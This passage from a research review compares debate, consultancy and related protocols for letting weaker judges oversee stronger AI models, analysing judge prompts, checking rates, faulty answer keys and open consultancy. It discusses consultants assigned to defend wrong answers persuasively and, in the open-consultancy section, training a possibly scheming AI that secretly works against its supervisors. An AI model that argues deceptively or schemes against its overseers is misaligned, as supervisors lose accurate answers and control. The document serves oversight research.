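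Two of the four clauses would do that. They require the judge to find a failing input before rejecting a solution, and otherwise to lean towards acceptance, so it will accept most solutions whose bugs it can't pin down. In debate, the critic may supply the failing input. In consultancy, the judge has to find one alone, which the 122B model is better able to do. This would explain why the prompt mattered most for the smaller judge in consultancy and hardly at all in debate. It is still a guess, because the researchers removed all four clauses together. Re-judging the same transcripts with each clause removed in turn would settle the question and take little compute.

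A prompt written to make the judge careful doubled the measured advantage of debate, whichever of its clauses were responsible. An experimenter who had used only the original wording would have had no reason to suspect this effect, because the debates looked fine.

### A judge that needed the longer prompt

The researchers repeated the prompt change with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, judging the transcripts of the larger model in the same family. This time the simpler prompt made the judge worse. Its macro-F1 fell by 6.9 points with only the solution, 6.2 points with the critic's assessment added, and 5.5 points after full debate (p < 0.001 for each). The 2.4-point fall after consultancy was not significant (p = 0.10).

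Some of the fall in the judge's score reflects unreadable verdicts rather than worse judgment, though the researchers do not say how much. The judge had to state its verdict in a fixed data format so that software could read it. After debate, more than 99% of its verdicts were readable with the original prompt, but only 87% were with the simpler one. The clauses removed from the prompt had apparently also helped this model structure its output.

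With gpt-oss as the judge, debate had no significant advantage over consultancy under either prompt (+1.4 points with the original, p = 0.23, and −1.6 points with the simpler one, p = 0.27). The simpler prompt lowered debate scores at least as much as consultancy scores. Shorter instructions therefore don't help every judge, and the wording can affect debate scores, contrary to what the Qwen results alone might suggest.

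In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, whether model judges used the labels on quotations depended on their instructions. In the Qwen experiment, the instructions changed how well the judge performed without a critic. Nobody re-judged the ARC-AGI-2 transcripts with a simpler prompt, so the advantages of 14.0 and 15.7 points on those puzzles may also depend on the judges' instructions.

### Judges that check and judges that don't

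Elasky and colleagues also wanted to know why debate helped with some pairings and not others. All the speaker models were better at checking solutions than writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but as critics they correctly classified 76% to 91% of the proposed solutions. Since this difference appeared in all five pairings, it can't explain why debate failed in two of them.

The researchers instead propose two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objection, by tracing the code or testing the rule, rather than only summarizing what each side said.

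The measure of checking comes from Claude Opus, which read a sample of the judges' written verdicts and answered a questionnaire. One question was whether the judge had done any derivation of its own. The rates below are for correct verdicts. The macro-F1 scores come from the published counts.

| Speakers and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution only | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
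|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.74 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the top three rows, where debate helped, the critic performed much better than the unaided judge, and the judge nearly always did some checking. In the bottom two rows, the critic performed little or no better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked much less after a critic had spoken. The checking rate for gpt-oss fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, far more than the margin of error of about 10 to 13 points on each rate. This judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of doing its own checking.

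Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters. The three pairings also involved the most capable models. With only five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful ones above the other two one time in ten by chance. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and recommend testing it on a small set of labelled problems before relying on debate.

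The gpt-oss scores also cast doubt on how much a judge's own checking improves its accuracy. That judge checked far less after hearing a critic, yet its macro-F1 was 0.792 with the solution alone and 0.787 after debate. If its checking had helped much, the score should have fallen more, though the critic's help may have made up the loss. What the reviewer counted as checking may also often have been superficial. In one verdict, the Qwen judge reran the sample inputs from the problem statement, went through a list of edge cases and approved a wrong solution. No human has yet confirmed the reviewer's coding.

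Re-judging the gpt-oss transcripts with the 35B Qwen judge could show whether the problem is the critic or the gpt-oss judge. If the Qwen judge gained from the critic, the problem would be the gpt-oss judge; otherwise, it would be the critic.

### Three debates read in full

Elasky and colleagues print three complete debates to show checking at work, and the transcripts are less tidy than their descriptions of them.

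One problem is to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or to answer "No" if none exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's code rejects only totals below *n*. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it outputs a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5. The judge approved this code when it saw the solution alone and rejected it after debate, and the researchers credit the critic with supplying the correct bound. In the transcript, however, the critic endorsed the code throughout. While preparing its opening speech, it worked out the correct bound and found that the code would fail, but it kept defending the code because its instructions forbade changing sides. The judge produced the failing input, and may have got the idea from the critic's assessment, which included a botched trace of a similar case.

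The second debate concerns a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. The proposer's grid contained the test pattern twice, at the top left and the bottom right. The critic noticed the second copy but decided that it might be legitimate and agreed with the grid. The judge reconsidered the objection the critic had dropped, concluded that the pattern appeared only once in each of the five worked examples, and correctly rejected the grid. The judge had accepted the grid after consultancy on the same puzzle.

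In the remaining debate, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, approved a faulty program over the critic's objection. The critic had misread the code twice, claiming that it multiplied the input by four and that it printed 0 for an input of zero. The judge looked at the code and correctly dismissed both claims. The program was wrong for another reason, which nobody in the debate had found. The researchers say that the program lacked a special case for an input of zero, that the critic pointed this out, and that the judge made up a line of code, but that line is in the printed program.

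In the two transcripts where the judge answered correctly, the critic had reached the wrong verdict. In the third, the judge answered incorrectly, and the critic had reached the right verdict for false reasons. Three transcripts chosen as illustrations can't overturn the rates in the table, but they show that a critic with the wrong verdict can still help a judge by drawing attention to where the error is. This is better than the judge copying the critic's verdict, but it depends on the judge checking for the error itself.

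Most of the benefit came early in the debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's initial assessment gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the first Qwen pairing, the shorter version cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 3.5 cents for consultancy and 6 cents for full debate, excluding the cost of the original solution. Adding a second independent consultant did not bring consultancy up to debate's performance. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but they did not improve its macro-F1.

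### When the answer key is wrong

Re-judging also keeps the list of correct answers fixed, and that list can distort the measured advantage of debate. In February 2026, before the experiments above, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate had done worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. Their speakers were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and their judges were the smaller GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. The worst results came from BigCodeBench+, their cleaned-up version of a set of 1,140 Python tasks with automatic tests. When two copies of GPT-5-mini each proposed a solution, the judge accepted 90% of the failing solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

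At the time, Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges. A judge who watches two confident speakers answer each other's objections may assume that at least one of them is right. When both solutions had failed the tests, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% of the time after consultancy.

In the later paper, Elasky and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that many of the solutions marked wrong were right. One task is to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both the start and the end, so 1 January to 10 January is ten days. Both speakers wrote code that returned ten values, and the judge approved it, but the test accepted only nine. The judge was therefore recorded as fooled by two wrong speakers, although all three had read the task correctly.

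Errors like this can make a better judge look worse. Suppose that 100 solutions fail the tests but 60 of them are correct. A perfect judge accepts those 60, so its measured rate of wrong acceptance is 60%. A judge that accepts only 39 of the 100 looks much better, but it must have rejected at least 21 correct solutions. If debate helps the judge see that a solution does what the task asks, scoring against a faulty answer key will count that improvement as an error.

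Before the February experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing them raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points. A later, more thorough review flagged at least one fault in 646 of the original 1,140 tasks, or 57%. AI models did most of that reviewing, with only a small informal check on their judgments, but they independently rediscovered nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. It is unclear how many of the 646 tasks still had those faults in the version used for the February debates.

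Still, faulty tests are unlikely to account for the whole result. A perfect judge would accept 90% of the failed solutions only if 90% of them were correct. This is possible, since GPT-5-mini's two solutions both passed in 82% of the rounds and faulty tests may have caused a good share of the remaining failures. But 90% would be surprisingly high for a dataset that had already been through one round of repairs. Elasky and colleagues do not report rescoring the February verdicts with the corrected answers, which would test this directly.

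GPT-5-nano also judged less accurately after debate on puzzles from ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, where the answer key was not in question because a solution is right only if every cell of the grid matches. With one GPT-5-mini proposer and a critic, it was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Faulty tests can't explain that difference, so the original complaint about credulous judges may have been partly right. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash later did better after debate on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They are much stronger models than GPT-5-nano, but they also heard from stronger critics, and no one has had them judge the February transcripts.

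## Why does a stronger judge widen the gap in some experiments and narrow it in others?

When Elasky and colleagues gave their programming transcripts to a larger judge model, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Two years earlier, Khan and colleagues had found the opposite on QuALITY, where better judges benefited more from debates but hardly any more from consultancies. Both teams kept the transcripts fixed, so the disagreement isn't due to the speakers. One difference is that the programming judges could see the whole problem, while the QuALITY judges couldn't see the story.

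### Several judges, the same QuALITY transcripts

Khan and colleagues produced debates and consultancies for 400 QuALITY questions and gave the transcripts to several judge models, from weaker ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo up to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo played every debater and consultant and also asked the consultants the judge's questions, so every judge read the same transcripts.

Debate beat consultancy with every judge, and its advantage grew with the capability of the judge model because debate accuracy rose while consultancy accuracy barely moved. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round of a debate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high. The researchers attributed the difference to weaker judges being unable to deliberate over a longer exchange.

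Because GPT-4-Turbo asked all the questions, the comparison measures how well each judge reads a consultancy, not how well it would question the consultant. A better judge might ask the question that brings out the missing passage. But the human results give little evidence of this, since people who questioned the speakers did not do significantly better than people who read finished transcripts.

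### Performance gap recovered

To compare judges of different ability, Khan and colleagues also used a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). It is the share of the distance between a judge's score without the story and its score with the story that a protocol makes up:

PGR = (score under the protocol − score without the story) ÷ (score with the story − score without the story).

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story or any arguments and 92.5% with the story. With debate it scored 75.6%, which recovers 27.6 of the 44.5 points between those two scores, or 62%. With consultancy it scored 54%, which recovers about 13%. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered about 60%. With more capable judges, debate's lead on this measure grew and the share that consultancy recovered fell.

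That fall can occur even if better judges do no worse in consultancy. Suppose two judges both score 50% without the story and 56% after consultancy. If the weaker judge scores 75% with the story, consultancy recovers 6 of 25 points, or 24%. If the stronger judge scores 95% with the story, consultancy recovers 6 of 45 points, or 13%. PGR falls because the stronger judge would gain more from reading the story, which it can't do in consultancy. PGR also requires a score for a judge with full information, so it has no obvious equivalent when the judge sees the whole problem from the start.

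### Why repeated votes helped only in debate

The majority voting described earlier raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by 4 points in debate, cutting its error rate by 19%, but lowered its accuracy by up to half a point in consultancy. The judge reasoned step by step, with some randomness in its output, and three votes were enough for the full gain in debate.

The arithmetic of voting explains most of this. If a judge has probability *x* of deciding a given transcript correctly, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability

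*x*² × (3 − 2*x*).

Voting strengthens whatever leaning the judge already has. It raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on a transcript the judge usually gets right, and lowers it from 20% to 10% on one the judge usually gets wrong. In most debates the judge leans towards the correct answer, so the gains outweigh the losses. In consultancy, a judge that tends to believe the consultant leans towards the correct answer when the consultant is right and the wrong answer when the consultant is wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancel.

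The debate gain was also smaller than it would have been if the judge's mistakes were random. The error rate fell by 4 points, or 19%, so it must have started near 21%, which puts the initial accuracy near 79%. If the judge had been 79% likely to be right on every debate, three votes would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. Accuracy reached only about 83%, so many of the mistakes must recur each time the judge reads the same transcript.

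Khan and colleagues take the loss in consultancy as further evidence that consultancy gets worse as judges get stronger. But the loss is only half a percentage point, or two questions out of 400, which is weak evidence for that claim. Voting also makes a judge more consistent without making it more capable.

Examples and training also helped some judges. Showing GPT-4-Turbo four finished debates with the correct answers raised its accuracy by about 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as the number of examples grew. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues made it as accurate as Claude 2.1 when it was trained only to give the right answer, but lowered its accuracy when it was trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. These results cover only debate, and similar training might also have improved the judging of consultancy.

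### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues varied the judge and the kind of task. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the speaker, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers. These models are old now, so the scores matter less than how the results change from one judge to the next.

Three tasks hid a text from the judge. They were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the speakers also saw an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing:

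- MMLU, exam questions on many subjects
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems with solutions written as code
- PrOntoQA, artificial logic puzzles
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions
- GPQA without the explanation

The ninth, MMMU, added images to college-level questions, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

In the main experiment, debates and assigned consultancies both lasted three rounds, and each speaker had about 150 words per turn. Because a debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one, a debate could contain twice as much argument, which was not the case in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

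Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but how it compared with a judge answering alone depended much more on which model was judging.

| Judge | Debate against judging alone, hidden text | Debate against judging alone, visible problem (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
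| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On problems the judge could see in full, debate helped only a judge of intermediate strength. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any protocol, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to learn from speakers no more capable than itself. On the hidden-text tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 did benefit from debates between copies of itself, because the copies had read the text and it hadn't.

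Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best on the hidden-text tasks when it could read the text itself. Even a weak judge apparently lost more by depending on debaters or consultants for the evidence than it gained from their help interpreting it.

The two versions of GPQA draw their questions from the same set and differ only in what the speakers know. The judge sees no expert explanation in either version, so comparing them can't show what happens when a judge gains access to the evidence.

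Kenton and colleagues compared the protocols for each judge separately, but did not test whether debate's advantage over consultancy differed between judges. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about when a judge needs help than about the debate advantage.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Kenton and colleagues also tried to improve the judges through their prompts. Six worked examples made no significant difference overall, although Khan and colleagues had seen a gain from four examples on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues expected judges to do better if they reasoned step by step before answering, but this either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspect that a weak judge attends less to the speakers' better reasoning when it works out its own answer.

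A judge's independent reasoning helps only if the judge reasons well enough. Some judges may try to do the critic's work and do it badly. The judge in Elasky and colleagues' Two Teams example made a similar mistake when it reported a nonexistent fault in code that both speakers had correctly approved.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates on visible problems that their strongest judge had got wrong, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. Often the debater with the correct answer had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to use the point. Of the 12 TruthfulQA errors, half came from ambiguous questions and only one came from a logical error by the judge.

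On QuALITY, by contrast, most wrong decisions by human judges involved evidence missing from the transcript. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites the same problem in Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human speakers, where many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A more capable judge could have avoided most of the logic errors, but it couldn't have read a passage that nobody quoted.

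### When the two speakers cooperate

Debate also did better with stronger judges in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but that experiment compared it with another two-speaker format, not consultancy. In that format, two models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and after each turn either could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model then gave the verdict. In the debates, the same models had to defend their original answers to the end.

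The 620 questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard collection. The researchers kept questions on which the speakers disagreed and one was right. The two pairs of speakers were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

To study the effect of the judge, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judge models on each dataset by how well they answered alone. With the first pair of speakers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points under the lowest-ranked judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points under the two higher ranks. The researchers left out the second pair because the judges' abilities did not vary significantly on those questions.

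Their formal model helps to explain why the result could reverse. Let *q* be the judge's chance of choosing the correct side when the speakers disagree, *T* the share of discussions that end in agreement on the correct answer, and *N* the share that end without agreement. Ignoring a few small error terms,

debate score = *q*

cooperation score = *T* + *N* × *q*.

The outcome of a debate always depends on the judge, but in cooperation the judge matters only when the speakers fail to agree. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all but 2 of 367 cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer more than 99% of the time. With *N* close to zero, the judge is more accurate with debate once *q* exceeds *T*. Cooperation averaged 56.5% for this pair, so a judge that picked the right side in more than about 57% of debates would have been more accurate with debate than with cooperation.

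The averages for the two judges that Jiang and colleagues used with both pairs of speakers show the same thing. The table gives each judge's unweighted average over the six combinations of dataset and speakers. In double consultancy, each speaker argues its case independently and the judge reads both arguments.

| Judge | Alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.3% | 54.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
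| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 59.4% | 51.7% | 62.2% |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini scored about 5 points higher than Gemma after double consultancy and after debate, but the two scored about the same after cooperation. Cooperation's lead over debate was smaller with GPT-4o-mini only because that judge scored higher after debate.

GPT-4o-mini nevertheless scored lower than Gemma when answering alone, which casts doubt on the ranking of judges. On GPQA with the first pair of speakers, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% alone and Gemma 26.2%, a difference of two questions out of 126, and both were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After debate on the same questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.9% and Gemma 50.0%. A judge's own score on problems far too hard for it is a poor measure of how well it can compare two arguments.

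Debate averaged 49.2% across both judges in this experiment, slightly below the 50% expected from picking a speaker at random. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive formats generally beat double consultancy, but double consultancy averaged 57.0%, higher than debate. Some of this difference may come from the judge's instructions, which differed between the two formats. The double-consultancy prompt told the judge to look for consistent units and definitions and to prefer derivations from first principles. Cooperation averaged 62.1%, but this is not clear evidence of successful oversight, since a judge that always trusted the stronger speaker in each pair would have averaged 64.6%.

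### An explanation from what the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues don't try to fully reconcile their results with those of Khan and Kenton, because the protocols, tasks and judges all differ. One explanation fits much of the evidence, though it is inferred from separate experiments and none of them found it directly. A stronger judge is better at using evidence. When the judge can't see the source material, this helps mainly in debate, because a consultant can withhold the decisive passage from any judge. When the judge can see the whole problem, a stronger judge can find the flaw itself and needs a critic less.

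For the hidden-text setting, suppose that a share *m* of transcripts lack the decisive evidence and that the judge can only guess on those. On the rest it is right with probability *u*. Its score is then

½ × *m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*.

If the missing share is larger in consultancy than in debate, the debate advantage is

(*m* in consultancy − *m* in debate) × (*u* − ½).

Debate's advantage grows as the judge gets better at using evidence. If decisive evidence is missing from 60% of consultancies and 20% of debates, the advantage is 4 points for a judge with *u* at 60% and 16 points for one with *u* at 90%. A judge that can't use evidence gains nothing from either protocol, which may be roughly what happened with Gemma 7B.

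For a visible problem with a wrong solution, let *f* be the chance that the judge finds the flaw unaided, *k* the chance that the critic points it out, and *v* the chance that the judge recognizes the flaw once the critic has done so. After consultancy the judge rejects the wrong solution with probability *f*. Debate adds

(1 − *f*) × *k* × *v*.

A better judge has a higher *v*, which increases the critic's benefit, but also a higher *f*, which reduces it. The hypothetical judges below hear a critic that identifies 70% of the flaws.

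| Judge | Finds the flaw alone (*f*) | Recognizes it when told (*v*) | Rejections after consultancy | Rejections after debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 5% | 20% | 5% | 18% | 13 points |
| Middling | 30% | 80% | 30% | 69% | 39 points |
| Strong | 80% | 95% | 80% | 93% | 13 points |

So a better judge should widen the gap up to a point and narrow it after that. The narrowing that Elasky and colleagues found when they upgraded their judge would come after that point. The results of Kenton and colleagues on visible problems also resemble this rise and fall, although they compared debate with the judge alone rather than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues had found earlier that debates between GPT-4 speakers on visible problems didn't help Claude 2 as a judge, and they suspected that it deliberated too weakly to benefit. When GPT-4 judged its own debates on ten sets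 of questions, on nine of them it did worse than it did without debate.

In this account, the critic's ability matters as much as the judge's. If *k* is low, debate adds little for any judge. This is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that the gap between critic and judge at classifying solutions predicted where debate helped, while the judge's raw capability didn't.

### Results that don't fit

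Human judges are the hardest case to explain. In the main results on QuALITY, their lead over the model judges was largest in consultancy, where they were supposed to have the least to work with. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore smaller for human judges than for model judges, although it was expected to be larger.

The formula assumes that a judge can only guess when the decisive passage is missing, which is too strict. A consultant with the correct answer can usually find a good quotation for it, so weak quotations and evasive replies are a reason for doubt, and people may notice them more readily than models did. Well-chosen quotations can also mislead the judge and push accuracy below 50%. Some effect like this seems necessary to explain the nearly flat consultancy scores that Khan and colleagues found for model judges, because the formula predicts that consultancy scores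 should also rise as the judge gets stronger, though more slowly than debate scores.

In the hidden-text tasks of Kenton and colleagues, stronger judges tended to be more accurate under every protocol, including consultancy. The judges questioned the consultants directly, so a stronger judge could have asked better questions. A capable judge may also have known some of the answers without seeing the text, since one of the tasks, BoolQ, asks about Wikipedia articles.

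There are also exceptions when the judge can see the problem. On the image questions, Gemini Pro 1.5 was both speaker and judge, so an opponent should have had little to add. Debate was not significantly better than judging alone (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues report that consultancy was significantly worse than debate, although their appendix on significance tests contradicts this for the image task. If the difference is real, it comes from the judge deferring to a misleading consultant when it would have done better alone, which visibility does not explain.

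The division into hidden and visible is too simple for questions of fact, because the same question can be closer to a hidden text for one judge and to a visible problem for another. Carro and colleagues kept the debater the same throughout their experiments, so the capability gap varied only with the judge. Nothing in the question about supersonic flight was hidden, but a person who had never heard of Concorde couldn't have reasoned their way to the answer, whereas a model could recall it.

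A direct test would vary both the judge's ability and its access to the evidence. An experimenter could give the same QuALITY debates and consultancies to several judge models and have each model judge them once with the story and once without it. If the explanation is right, debate's advantage should grow with the judge's ability when the story is hidden, but shrink among the more capable judges when they can read the story, because they can find the omitted passage themselves.

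## How much of the advantage remains when consultancy gets a fairer baseline?

In debate, unlike standard consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, the speakers can reply to each other, and someone always defends the correct answer. A standard consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, and nobody speaks for the right one. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers have tried versions of consultancy that remove some of them.

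| Protocol | Does the judge hear both sides? | Do the speakers reply to each other? | Who picks the answer to defend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard consultancy | No | No | A coin toss |
| Ensembled consultancy | Yes, but separately | No | Nobody, as both answers get a speaker |
| Double consultancy | Yes, together | No | Usually nobody, as both answers get a speaker |
| Open consultancy | No | No | The speaker |
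| Debate | Yes, together | Yes | Nobody, as both answers get a speaker |

In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, without comparing them, and the experimenter averages the two assessments. This cancels out a general tendency to believe consultants. Suppose an honest consultant makes the judge 80% confident in the correct answer, and a dishonest one makes the judge 60% confident in the wrong answer. In standard consultancy, the judge believes both and is right half the time. In the ensemble, the correct answer gets 80% from one session and 40% from the other, which averages to 60%, so the ensemble picks the correct answer. It does so whenever the honest consultant is more convincing than the dishonest one.

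### Both sides without an exchange

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. It used 433 QuALITY questions and hid the stories from the judge. The speakers were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, trained first on transcripts from earlier experiments and then to persuade the judge. Each speaker made two speeches, and the judge asked no questions. The consultants had practised only standard consultancy, but they also supplied the speeches for the ensembled and double versions.

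The researchers also trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to imitate the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in the experiments by Michael and Khan. They told it that half of all consultants were wrong and that a weak case was a reason to reject the answer. Ordinary GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The retrained judge agreed 36% of the time before the consultants had practised persuading it and about 50% afterwards.

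The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over successive stages of the speakers' training. The last two columns split the questions by whether the speaker model would have defended the correct answer if free to choose. It would have done so on 66% of the questions.

| Protocol | All questions | Model would choose correctly | Model would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
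| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led standard consultancy by nine points, even though this judge had no general tendency to believe consultants. Showing the judge both sides separately cut the lead to five points, and showing them together cut it to two. So about seven of the nine points came from giving the judge a case for each answer, which doesn't require a debate.

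Debate's remaining two-point lead over double consultancy may not come from the speakers' replies either. In a separate test, each side made only one speech, so nobody could reply and a debate looked the same to the judge as a double consultancy. One-speech debates scored as well as two-speech debates. They also started level with one-speech double consultancy and pulled ahead only as the speakers trained. In the main experiment, training raised the debate score by four points (p < 0.000001) but did not clearly raise any of the consultancy scores. Debate's lead over double consultancy was therefore probably close to zero at first and larger than two points by the end.

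The last column is more favourable to debate. Where the speaker model would have picked the wrong answer, debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 points elsewhere. Arnesen and colleagues don't test whether those two leads differ, but a difference would matter because a supervisor needs the most help where the stronger model is mistaken.

### Two consultants who may agree

Adding a second consultant helped much less in Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments. In their double consultancy, two copies of the speaker model each wrote a solution and defended it without seeing the other's work, and the judge gave a verdict on each solution. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24). Debate scored 0.833 with the same judge and prompt. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the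 judge, adding the second consultant lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

The researchers don't establish why the smaller judge's score fell, though the judge may have had trouble keeping two programs and two defences apart. Its accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The researchers call both tests preliminary.

Double consultancy means different things in the two experiments. Arnesen and colleagues assigned opposite answers to the two consultants, so exactly one was right and the judge could look for the stronger case. In the programming experiment, the consultants chose their answers independently, so both could be right or both wrong. The speaker model paired with the 35B judge solves 73.7% of these problems. If its two attempts failed independently, both would succeed on 54% of problems and both would fail on 7%, so the judge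 would see one right and one wrong solution on only 39%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real share of such mixed pairs was probably lower. When both copies make the same mistake, the second defence makes it look better supported.

The purposes also differed. Elasky and colleagues wanted to know whether debate won only because it used more computation. A second consultant is a reasonable control for that, but it doesn't test whether the judge would do as well with a case against the solution and no exchange between the debaters. Their openings-only debate, in which the judge sees the solution and the critic's initial assessment, comes closer to testing this, and it preserved the full benefit of debate.

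The tasks may also matter. On a QuALITY question, a second consultant brings new passages from a story that the judge can't read, while a judge on a programming task already has the whole problem. But Jiang and colleagues' judges could see the full questions and always heard opposing answers, and they scored higher after double consultancy than after debate. This suggests that opposing answers matter more than hidden texts, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

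### Letting the consultant choose

Open consultancy keeps a single speaker but lets it choose which answer to defend, instead of assigning one by coin toss. Fabien Roger proposed it in *Open consultancy* (2024) as a way to get true answers even from a scheming AI, meaning one that secretly works against its supervisors. The developer asks the model to pick an answer and justify it, and rewards it according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be correct. After training, the developer accepts whatever answer the model picks.

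In the earlier example, the judge gave the honest consultant 80% and the dishonest one 60%. That judge is useless in standard consultancy because it believes everyone. But a consultant rewarded for the judge's confidence earns 0.8 by telling the truth and 0.6 by lying, so training pushes it towards the truth. This works even if the judge can't detect a lie, as long as it finds lies a little less convincing than true answers on the questions used for training.

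Roger argues that this can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge gives true cases an average score of 60% and false ones 55%, but each score varies randomly by up to 30 points in either direction, with every size of error equally likely. If the higher-scoring side wins the debate, the judge is right only 58% of the time. A consultant that can't predict these errors does best by telling the truth every time, so its answers are always right. The example assumes that hearing the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger admits is unrealistic.

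An open consultant can also work through a problem before committing to an answer. A debater assigned to one side of a mathematical question has little reason to show an honest calculation that might support the other side. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy, with proper training, would beat both standard consultancy and debate on QuALITY. He urged researchers to use open consultancy as their baseline.

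Akbir Khan, who led the QuALITY experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, objected that nothing guarantees that the truth is more convincing when only one side speaks. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In debate, the judge compares the two and sees which is false. If the false argument is more convincing on its own, training teaches an open consultant to give the wrong answer every time. Roger replied that only experiments could show how often this happens.

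The ensembled scores of Arnesen and colleagues allow only a rough estimate, because the consultants in that experiment never chose their answers. The ensemble is right exactly when the honest case is the more convincing one, which was true of 72% of questions. A consultant that could predict every reaction of the judge would tell the truth on those questions and lie on the other 28%, giving an accuracy of 72%, slightly below debate's 77%. A consultant that could predict only that honest cases usually do better would have reason to tell the truth more often. So Roger's method might well beat debate when the consultant predicts the judge imperfectly, but lose that advantage as the consultant learns the judge's weaknesses.

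### When the chosen answer is wrong

Kenton and colleagues measured how judges respond to open consultants, without the training that Roger had in mind. They reused the standard consultancies they had already collected, keeping only those in which the consultant happened to defend the answer that the same model gives when asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-text problems and 71% of the image questions.

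Open consultancy was compared with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other opposes it. Open debate only labels the debaters in existing debates, so the debate score stays practically the same and the change of baseline affects only consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared or reversed in this comparison. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, the best debate judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did worse in debate.

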